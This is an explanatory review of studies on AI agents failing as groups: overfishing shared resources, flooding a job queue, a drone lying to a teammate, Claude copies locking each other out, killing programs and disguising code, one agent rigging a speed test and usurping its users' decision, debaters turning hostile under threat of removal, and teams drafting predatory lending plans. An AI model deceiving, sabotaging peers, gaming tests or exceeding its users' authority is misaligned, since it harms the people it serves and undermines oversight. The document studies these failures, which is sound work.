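*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this lake into a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a language model fished for 12 months. Each month they chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, used the same arithmetic. The researchers tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario, and counted a run as surviving if the resource lasted all 12 months.

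GPT-4o survived most often, in 53.3 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo at 40, Qwen-110B at 20 and GPT-4 at 6.7. Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month or two.

Much of this failure came from the individual models. When Piatti and colleagues asked a model by itself how much to catch, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Many of these collapses therefore don't count as group misalignment under the strict definition, because the model fell short of the same standard when alone. Talking to each other helped the agents. Among the four best models, overuse rose by 22 per cent when the researchers removed the discussion.

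The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Average survival rose by about four months. They see this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, which many models couldn't work out for themselves, so knowing the limit may explain the improvement. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results and found that explicit limits helped older models most, which fits this explanation. Models trained to reason also did better in their tests than general models of similar size.

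Cooperation could break down even after a good start. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Newer models still fail when resources are tight. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each of five agents needs seven fish per round and drops out for good if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. When the sustainable catch was 50 fish and the agents needed 35 in total, 52.5 per cent of runs lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. When the lake shrank so that supply over the whole game only just matched need, 5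 per cent did. In a third version, the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, and no run succeeded.

Rehm also let agents write and vote on binding laws. This raised the success rate to 75 per cent when fish were plentiful, but hardly changed it when they were scarce. The first improvement is uncertain because it loses statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

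In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether collapse under scarcity is unavoidable. They used four agents acting as electricity users, each with a private battery and access to a shared reserve. The reserve refilled at a rate that depended on how full it was. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply running, and none could communicate or see what the others had drawn.

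Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all maintained the reserve when its maximum refill rate covered their demand. When demand exceeded that rate by 20 per cent, all three drained it. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, and the agents later ran short of power.

The researchers then calculated that perfectly selfish users would keep the reserve going if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The agents therefore did worse than selfishness alone would predict, and they behaved like selfish users who care much less about the future. In the classic tragedy of the commons, sound self-interest leads users to deplete the resource, whereas these agents depleted it through short-sightedness and did worse by their own objective.

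Agents appear to manage shared resources better in some recent results. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents equal power over a shared pool of money that doubled each round. GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and two smaller models each preserved the pool in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two of five. But this game gives agents less incentive to overuse the pool than GovSim does. Taking another 3 dollars from the pool earns an agent 1 dollar but costs it 75 cents, because each agent receives a quarter of whatever remains, so the agent gains only 25 cents overall.

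### Flooding a job queue

Agents already share resources that they can overuse, as fishers can overuse a fishery. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) calls these resources "artificial commons" and lists open-source codebases, public databases and computing power. Anthropic's job queue is an example. Agents sent it 2.4 million requests, and it accepted 117.

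An agent can improve its chance of getting a slot by polling more often. Suppose ten agents are waiting for a slot and each asks for it once a second. The slot goes to whichever asks first after it opens, so each agent has a one in ten chance. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests, and its chance rises to about 77 per cent. The others fall below 3 per cent each, so they have good reason to speed up too. Once all ten ask 30 times a second, each is back to a one in ten chance, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. If handling requests uses bandwidth that the jobs need, every agent ends up worse off than at the start.

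In Anthropic's run, about one request in 20,500 succeeded. Unlike an empty lake, a queue can recover as soon as the agents slow down. But an agent that slows down alone only loses its place to the others.

Anthropic thinks identical agents' tendency to make the same choices, which it also saw in its pricing game, made the problem worse. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this tendency in a simpler task. Two agents had to collect coloured balls without communicating, and if both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With the randomness in the models' output turned off, the agents never finished the task. They picked the same ball, noticed the collision, and both switched to the same new ball. Naming one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the names didn't tell them which balls to take.

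Randomness only partly solves this. If five identical agents each choose one of five time slots at random, the chance that they all pick different slots is just under 4 per cent. Yuan and colleagues did much better by prompting each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and its own role. In GovSim, agents prompted this way had a total catch of 400, compared with 207 for agents prompted to predict one another's moves.

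### Taking advantage of weaker agents

When agents have unequal power or information, one can gain at the expense of another. Borah tested this with three more versions of the money game. In the first, a "boss" chose after seeing what the other three had taken. In the second, a "king" also chose last, but could take everything that remained. In the third, the king could lie about the size of the pool before the others chose.

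Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king that could lie. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved it in every run with a king. Ignorance of how much one can sustainably take doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-4o-mini got every question right in a test on this, yet its groups with a king emptied the pool in the first round. When the pool survived in runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as one would expect when the players know which round is the last.

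Huang and colleagues studied how agents shut each other out of cheap computing time. Three agents, A, B and C, each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. The computer was cheap for 20 hours, after which the price rose fivefold. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this to move C ahead of B, though B wasn't necessarily shut out of the cheap time in all four. A never helped B. Sometimes A described moving C forward as "Creating an ally", and sometimes it reasoned that the move would unsettle its rivals without hurting itself. C often moved A forward in return.

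When promoting another agent was free, A and C tended to alternate and use up all 20 cheap hours, so both finished and B did not. No agent could afford to run a stage at the higher price, and each job needed ten hours, so at most two agents could finish. If the agents had taken turns, all three would have completed the first stage after 18 hours and none could have completed the second. The alliance was unfair to B, but it completed more jobs than taking turns would have.

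Huang and colleagues found deception in another experiment, in which two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone knew the values and reported them to the other, which could not check them and chose its cell first. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values (56 per cent) were false, and every run included false values.

Most often, the first drone reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. The second drone then took a cell that was really worth 1 and left the 2 for the first. The drones' instructions were to maximise the team's score and, subject to that, their own. If the drones take both cells anyway, the lie raises the first drone's score without changing the team's, so it fits the instructions. To call this group misalignment, one would also have to show that the same model reports honestly when it has nobody to mislead.

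Better information also helped in bargaining, though less consistently. Huang and colleagues had a supplier and a buyer haggle over a price, with 80 units between the supplier's cost and the most the buyer would pay. When the supplier knew the buyer's limit, it captured up to 56 per cent of this amount in one version of the game and 68 per cent in the other. A vague hint that the buyer was in a hurry slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. When the supplier knew for certain that the buyer was in a hurry and had no alternative, almost all negotiations failed in one version. Some of this is probably noise, since each condition had only three runs.

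This experiment varied what the supplier knew, not its capability, so it doesn't show whether stronger models take advantage of weaker ones. The pricing experiments of Bichler and colleagues give mixed evidence on this. Their language models earned more than slower learning algorithms but lost most of the profit to coin betting, a much simpler method. In these markets, how a seller responded to its rival's prices mattered more than its general sophistication.

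A group can also exclude a member by vote. Agents in Rehm's fishery often proposed laws that would remove an agent, but only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed when a preview named the agent to be removed. When Rehm put one removal law to the vote many times, it passed 8 per cent of the time if the preview named an immediate victim and 55 per cent if the removal would only happen in a later crisis. Self-interest also affected votes. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they would remove another agent and 3 per cent when they would remove itself.

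### Three agents with incompatible orders

Agents with different goals for the same resource may fight over it. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in real use and then set up an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The program ran on a shared machine, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

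The agents sabotaged one another in tests of every model. They locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as harmless or as another agent's work.

Each agent deployed its version, then found that it had been replaced without explanation. A deliberate attack would look the same as a colleague following a different order, but all of the models quickly and wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. An agent that believes this will defend its work, for example with a script that keeps shutting down competing programs. This gives the other agents real evidence of hostility, even though no agent was hostile at first.

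Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended in *force* if one agent locked the others out, in *passivity* if all but one gave up, and in a *truce* if all agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended in force or remained unsettled after four hours. Agents often reached a truce once they realised the others had conflicting orders. They then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

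The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic counted those episodes as truces, so these results don't necessarily show that better models are more restrained. A more capable model can also use force sooner. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had the access rights to shut out the other two and that doing so might harm "real colleagues", but it weighed that harm against an endless conflict. Anthropic concludes that the ability to resolve a conflict doesn't simply improve with other capabilities.

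A truce between agents can also cause problems. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between their versions and let the winner keep the codebase. In one, the agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two dropped the task their users had given them. The agents had settled the conflict by making a decision that belonged to their users.

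### Debating under threat of removal

Unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiment, those in *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) were told that they were rivals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed a task over several rounds, in either an ordinary debate or a competitive one. In the competitive debate, they were told that there could be only one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform", but also that completing the task came first.

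Another language model scored the answers for four kinds of competitive behaviour: exaggeration of one's own work, attacks on opponents, inflammatory language and flattery. The researchers combined these scores into an over-competition score. They also measured the accuracy of answers to search questions and, for open-ended tasks, the share of claims that the evidence supported. In some debates, a separate judge gave fair comments on each proposal after every round.

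| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

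The threat made the agents more competitive on every task, and their answers got worse. The effect was much larger for open-ended tasks, perhaps because tasks with a correct answer give agents something to agree on. The share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 14.7 to 80.7 per cent in the persuasion task but fell from 25.4 to 17.5 per cent for research proposals.

A fair judge made the agents less competitive and their open-ended answers more factual, but it halved their accuracy on search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the guesses that hard searches need. A judge that favoured particular agents regardless of their answers mainly increased flattery.

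These agents could compete only with words, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threat of removal would lead to sabotage. As in Anthropic's experiment, capability did not reliably predict restraint. Of the ten models in a larger group, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest on a public leaderboard and was also the most competitive, while GPT-5 was among the more restrained.

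## Why will a team do what a single agent refuses?

Agents can do harm together even when they share a goal and aren't competing. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 a request from a fictional bank that wanted to raise its profit on consumer loans by 25 per cent. The bank's most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities, who extended their loans, refinanced them or paid late fees. Working alone, the model refused to help target these customers and proposed services to improve their finances. But a team of agents running on the same model planned to find customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, sell them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle, and keep records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

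### How dividing a task removes a constraint

Suppose a manager agent receives the bank's request and splits it among four other agents. One estimates revenue for each type of customer, another looks up how competitors advertise, a third drafts a repayment schedule and a fourth puts the pieces together. An agent asked only to estimate revenue has no reason to refuse, because that is ordinary work. The harm comes from combining the pieces and aiming the result at people who will struggle to repay. The manager knows who those people are, but the other agents may not unless it tells them.

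*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes this step formally. A principal agent receives a task *x* and can give a subordinate an instruction *d*. The principal may delegate nothing, forward the whole task, or forward a changed version that leaves out sensitive context or rephrases the intent. The paper calls the last option partial delegation. The subordinate then sees neither *x* nor the principal's reasoning, so it can refuse only because of something in *d*.

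This can happen without any agent acting in bad faith. The manager may leave out the constraint because it seems irrelevant to a revenue estimate, and the agent given the task may produce a good estimate.

### Ten consultancies and two software teams

Shen and colleagues built ten consultancy tasks and two software tasks in which the profitable choice conflicts with the ethical one. They based the consultancy tasks on major enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, writing client requests that could tempt a firm into conduct similar to what the agencies had acted against. One request, from a bank, is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations of discriminatory lending. The agents emailed one another in roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and a communications director wrote the final proposal.

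In the software tasks, a project manager divided the work among coding agents. One task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In each task, the team could not fully meet both its business goal and its ethical goal.

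Language models graded the proposals on two scales from 1 to 7. The business scale came from consulting competitions and covered savings, speed and how specific the recommendations were, among other criteria. The ethics scale had eight criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution, including discrimination and privacy. For the software tasks, which didn't need graders, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs on new data and measured total views against the share of false articles, and average cost against missed cases of sepsis.

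On average, teams scored higher than lone agents on business and lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points. Some of this gap arose because lone agents refused more often, and refusals averaged 6.86. Without refusals the gap was still 2.27 points, so most of it comes from requests that the lone agent accepted but answered with a less harmful proposal than the team's. When the client wanted to expand a social media app, for example, lone agents averaged 6.53 on ethics and teams 3.41.

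The business scores are less informative because the grading instructions penalise a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. A lone agent that declined to target poor borrowers was therefore bound to lose points.

Language-model graders might reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals. They asked the raters to judge what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, without telling them whether a team or a lone agent had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave teams 0.38 and lone agents 0.72, while the models gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. Only one person rated each proposal, and the human and model ratings correlated only moderately (0.57), so the check is stronger evidence that teams score lower than of how much lower they score.

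### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find what went wrong. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, completed them without considering the ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for unverified sources, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model's judgement alone.

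One news team shows how a constraint can survive on paper and still have no effect. An agent wrote in the project's documentation that the program should minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, which gave each one a priority of

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest priority first. False articles made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for the lone agent in the matching run. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of failure "constraint drift": a rule still appears in the prompt or the final explanation, but it no longer governs the action that matters. The formula would make sense for a list of suspicious articles that moderators should check first, so the second agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. If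 so, this was a failure of coordination, and the team did not knowingly trade accuracy for views.

The communications director wrote the whole proposal and could have judged it, so narrow tasks can't fully explain the consultancy results. But the director depended on what the other agents sent. When some agents objected or refused to take part, their colleagues ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them, so the director heard mainly from agents that had gone along with the request.

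A team that goes ahead if any member is willing is much less likely to refuse than a single agent. Suppose each agent in a team of five refuses a request half the time. If they decide independently, all five refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. Agents running on the same model probably refuse in similar situations, so the team's true refusal rate would be higher, but still lower than a lone agent's.

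Objections that did get through often changed a proposal's wording but not its substance. Developers train agents to be helpful, and an agent that disliked a colleague's suggestion tended to add a caveat. In the loan proposal, the agents' concerns led to the plan to keep records for regulators, which protects the bank but doesn't help its customers.

These explanations come from reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues did not test them, for instance by forcing teams to answer every objection. Their printed example of ignored objections comes from a version of the loan task in which the prompts told agents to disregard ethics. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap under ordinary prompts comes from ignored objections.

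### Reviewers that approved work conflicting with their own

The coding agents had to get another agent's approval before finishing a piece of work. In one run of the news task, the agent writing the evaluation script came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent that had written the ranking engine for approval. The reviewer, whose own algorithm was more balanced, approved the script without mentioning the conflict.

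Reviewers usually ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed. Such tests can show that a script runs without errors, but not whether it serves the same purpose as the rest of the program. To notice the conflict, the reviewer would have had to compare the script with its own code, which the usual check did not include. Shen and colleagues suggest that review can make matters worse, because each agent may check its own work less carefully if it assumes another agent is responsible for ethics.

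In later versions of the software tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. This did not reliably bring teams up to the level of a lone agent, which suggests that reviewers need more than a broader question.

### Does the structure of the team matter?

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents. They varied the hierarchy, who could email whom, the share of specialists and the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics. Only the last made much difference. In the consultancies with the best trade-offs between business and ethics, either all the agents had ordinary prompts or all were told to ignore ethics. When a few agents in an otherwise ordinary team were told to ignore ethics, the team's ethics score fell without a matching gain in business.

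This fits poorly with the explanation based on narrow tasks, which predicts clearly worse results from teams full of specialists. Perhaps dividing the work at all causes most of the harm. The software results with Opus 4.1 are consistent with this. Lone agents scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight agents all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85.

### Newer models and other developers' models

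One might hope that the gap would disappear as developers train better-aligned models. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. If the new model were simply more cautious, lone agents and teams would both score higher and the gap would stay the same. If its caution carried over better to teams, the gap would shrink. They distinguished the two with a regression:

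ethics score = baseline + *b*₁ × (team) + *b*₂ × (newer model) + *b*₃ × (team and newer model)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The gap is *b*₁ for Opus 4.1 and *b*₁ + *b*₃ for Opus 4.5. *b*₂ is the change in the lone agent's score. The scores here run from 0 to 1, so the first gap in the table is about the same size as the 2.92 points reported earlier.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 | Change in lone agent's score |
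|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

The gap between teams and lone agents nearly closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, almost entirely because the teams improved while the lone agents' scores barely changed. On the news task, both improved by the same amount, so the gap remained.

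The improvement on sepsis did not last. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, teams of one manager and eight coders without peer review scored 35 percentage points below the lone agent with Opus 4.6 and 36 points below with Opus 4.7. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about 1 point. Given these results and Mythos Preview's very different gaps on the two tasks, an operator can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general capability or from its gap on a different task.

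Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, but the reasons are not reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, so working in a team could do little to lower its score. Under the strict definition, this is a failure of the model, not group misalignment. Agents running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made their teams less effective. Because the OpenAI models were not trained on Anthropic's constitution, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published specification. Differences again appeared in only some tasks, including a gap of 1.4 points on the loan request.

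A lone agent doesn't always behave better than a team. *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems* put agents in charge of ten simulated survivors of a plane crash. The lone agent took command and gave orders. Teams of three sometimes left medical decisions to the survivors, but their members also contradicted each other about who was alive. This is weak evidence, because there were only three runs of each kind and the instructions may have pushed the lone agent towards taking charge.

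Shen and colleagues claim only that on some realistic tasks, a model meets its developer's standard when it works alone but not when it works in a team. Their results support this, but not the broader claim that teams are usually less ethical than lone agents, since the gap depends heavily on the model and the task.

### A company that lost the cause of an outage

Information can also disappear as agents report to one another. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (Krishnan, Strange Loop Canon) describes an exploratory simulation of a service company with five agents, handling operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. A decision to hold back an approval had helped cause an outage at one of the company's main customers.

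The finance agent summarised the problem as one of "release timing" and did not mention the decision. The engineering agent read this summary and left the decision out of its own altogether. The operations agent then used the engineering summary to update the work order. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause. They also showed the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough for the company to owe the customer a review and a credit.

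All five agents received decisive evidence in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. A single agent given the same events kept the facts straight. Krishnan thinks the agents preferred to stay consistent with their earlier accounts and were reluctant to go beyond their job descriptions.

The essay does not report the number of runs or name the model, and Krishnan tried several scenarios that did not produce the effect before finding some that did. The simulation shows that a team can lose a fact that a single agent keeps, but not how often this happens. In the failed attempts, when every agent could read the same lasting document, the team behaved like "a group editing one note" and the effect did not appear. This fits the idea that the loss came from relying on one another's summaries, although Krishnan did not test this by changing only the shared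 document.

### Are the agents behaving like bystanders?

Shen and colleagues compare the reviewers' behaviour to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people to do less when others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested it with students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported the seizure before the voice cut out, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané proposed that the presence of others spreads the responsibility for helping and the potential blame for not helping, and lets each person assume that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

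An effect of this size would not be enough to explain the worst team results. If five bystanders each have a 31 per cent chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. A person alone is almost equally likely to act, although with five bystanders help comes later. But some of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams did far worse than a lone agent on the sepsis task.

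The participants also differed in what they knew. Every student heard the seizure, but in Srinivasan and colleagues' basic teams, an agent noticed harmful results in only about 27 per cent of sepsis runs and 7 per cent of news runs. In the remaining runs, no agent was a bystander in the original sense, because none had noticed the harm. An agent might skip testing the whole program because it thinks that is a colleague's job, which would be a kind of diffusion of responsibility, or just because its instructions were to write one module.

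To measure how much of the gap these behaviours could account for, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. They then compared lone agents with teams that matched on all three. Across five models, the sepsis gap fell from 24 percentage points to 4, so the three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of it. The news gap fell only from 12 points to 10, or by 16 per cent. Neither figure shows that differences in these behaviours caused the gaps, because the researchers assigned agents to work alone or in teams but did not assign them to test, notice or fix anything.

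A comparison on the sepsis task gives better evidence for diffusion of responsibility. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap. Making one coder responsible raised the average safety score by about 26 points over the basic team. Both versions allowed agents to fix problems in other agents' modules, so an agent that merely follows instructions should have stepped in in either case. The difference looks like diffusion, but the single coder also had safety as a dedicated task, while the eight had to fit it around their other work.

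A cleaner test would give agents identical instructions and vary only how many others they believe have received them. A preregistered experiment in Arslan (2026), *Audit Without Verification*, found no support for a related prediction about shared responsibility. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, apply the term "bystander effect" to agents that adopt their peers' wrong answers, which is closer to conformity. For now, diffusion of responsibility is a plausible partial explanation on some tasks, but the agents' narrow instructions explain some of the same behaviour without it.

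### The problem of many hands

In the *problem of many hands*, so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980) described this problem in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. It is about how we judge people afterward, so by itself it doesn't predict what they will do. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) also treats diffusion as a matter of blame. It proves that if several agents decide in sequence and each contributes meaningfully, then in some cases more than one of them is responsible for the outcome.

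The problem of many hands probably doesn't explain why the teams in Shen and colleagues' tasks wrote harmful proposals. Agents might take less care if they expected to escape blame, but nothing in the tasks threatened an individual agent with punishment. The problem does arise afterwards, for anyone who has to decide which agent was at fault for the loan proposal.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because every member of a group could use it, which would leave nobody responsible. The excuse would often have been true in Shen and colleagues' consultancies, since the teams carried on without the agents that objected. Thompson proposes appointing particular people in advance to monitor how an organisation is set up and correct its flaws. In a team of AI agents, these monitors would need authority over how the manager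 divides the work, what each agent sees and what happens when an agent objects.

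## How does a group override its members' judgement?

In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, some agents objected to a plan and the other agents ignored them. But a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject even when all of them vote and their votes count equally.

Suppose three agents have to decide whether to release a piece of software. They agree that it should go out if it has passed its tests and company policy permits the release, and otherwise not. They vote as follows:

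| | Tests passed? | Policy permits? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each agent's are consistent. Most of the agents think the software passed its tests, and most think policy permits the release, yet most oppose it. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. For example, two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one finds the defendant liable.

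The group has to choose which votes to follow. If it votes on the two conditions and derives the decision from them, it releases software that two of its three members want to hold back. If it votes on the release itself, it holds the software back even though it has recorded that both conditions hold. With more conditions, a decision derived from the votes on them can go against every member's judgement. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the measure would work and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable, yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

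Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved, as they summarise in their 2004 sequel, that no procedure for combining judgements can satisfy certain minimal conditions and also guarantee a consistent result. To be consistent, a group must sometimes overrule a majority of its members on some question.

For the software release, voting on the conditions approves every release that a direct vote would approve, and some others. An agent that votes for release also accepts both conditions, so a majority for release is also a majority for each condition. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80 per cent of the time, and all the judgements are independent. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions approves the release about 80 per cent of the time and a direct vote about 70 per cent. When only one condition holds, the two methods wrongly approve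 it about 9 and 7 per cent of the time, respectively. A direct vote is the better choice if a wrong release is much worse than a delay.

The same inconsistency can build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must then decide in September whether to cut other spending. The earlier votes constrain the later one, whatever the members now think. A team of agents that stores each vote in shared memory as settled could likewise commit itself to a step that most of its members oppose.

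### The pull of the majority

Unlike the agents in the voting examples, agents that can see one another's opinions often change their minds. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* by showing one agent at a time the others' opinions and having it choose its own. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions, on topics ranging from immigration and gun control to cats and dogs. The agents saw neither arguments nor their own previous choices.

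The researchers describe the state of a population with a number *m*, which is the number of agents that support the first opinion minus the number that support the second, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if they are evenly split. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

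*P*(*m*) = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin, so *P* always lies between 0 and 1. β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high values even a small majority almost determines its choice. *h* is the agent's built-in bias, positive if it favours the first opinion and negative if it favours the second. A majority can cancel the bias because the formula adds *m* and *h*.

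The formula also predicts where a population will settle. If each agent chooses the first opinion with probability *P*, the expected value of *m* is *P* − (1 − *P*), or 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. The population stops drifting when this matches the *m* that the agents already see:

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with an outside field. A magnet can stay magnetised against a weak field for a long time. The equation implies that a population of agents can likewise stay on the side its members are biased against.

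### How a population gets stuck

As an illustration, suppose the first opinion is the better one and take β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.05. These are example values, not measurements of a particular model. When the others are evenly split and exert no pull, an agent chooses the better view 54 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when some of the population already holds the worse view:

| Share holding the worse view | Chance that the next agent chooses it | What happens to the share |
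|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | falls |
| 55% | 54% | falls |
| 58% | 58% | could go either way |
| 70% | 74% | rises |
| 91% | 91% | stays |
| 95% | 93% | falls |

If fewer than about 58 per cent of the agents start with the worse view, the population moves to the better one. If more do, it settles with 91 per cent holding the worse view, even though every agent leans slightly towards the better one. Chance could eventually move a small population out of this state, but this may take a very long time.

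A strong enough bias towards the better view prevents this. With β = 1.5, the trap disappears when *h* exceeds about 0.14, where an agent facing an even split chooses the better view 60 per cent of the time. With β = 3, the limit rises to about 0.43, so a population can get stuck even if its agents would choose the better view up to 93 per cent of the time when facing an even split.

De Marzo and colleagues observed the same pattern in populations of 50 agents. When agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently converged on self-identification. When 70 per cent started with biological sex classification, runs ended with either option, and when 90 per cent did, virtually all runs ended with biological sex classification. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always converged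 on renewable energy. Agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, did not get stuck on biological sex classification either.

The equation predicts that a population can get stuck for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 per cent with a Gemini model and 30 per cent with GPT-5 Mini. To test this, the researchers started populations with 95 per cent of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. Populations tended to stay on that side where the equation predicted they could get stuck, while the others returned to the model's preferred side.

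A group can keep a new opinion after the agents that caused the change are gone. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a population of 50, then removed them. On the gender pair, the population switched sides and stayed there. On renewable energy, it returned to its original opinion, even when 225 such agents were added and removed. Adding stubborn agents on purpose is an attack, but once they leave, the ordinary agents maintain the new opinion on their own.

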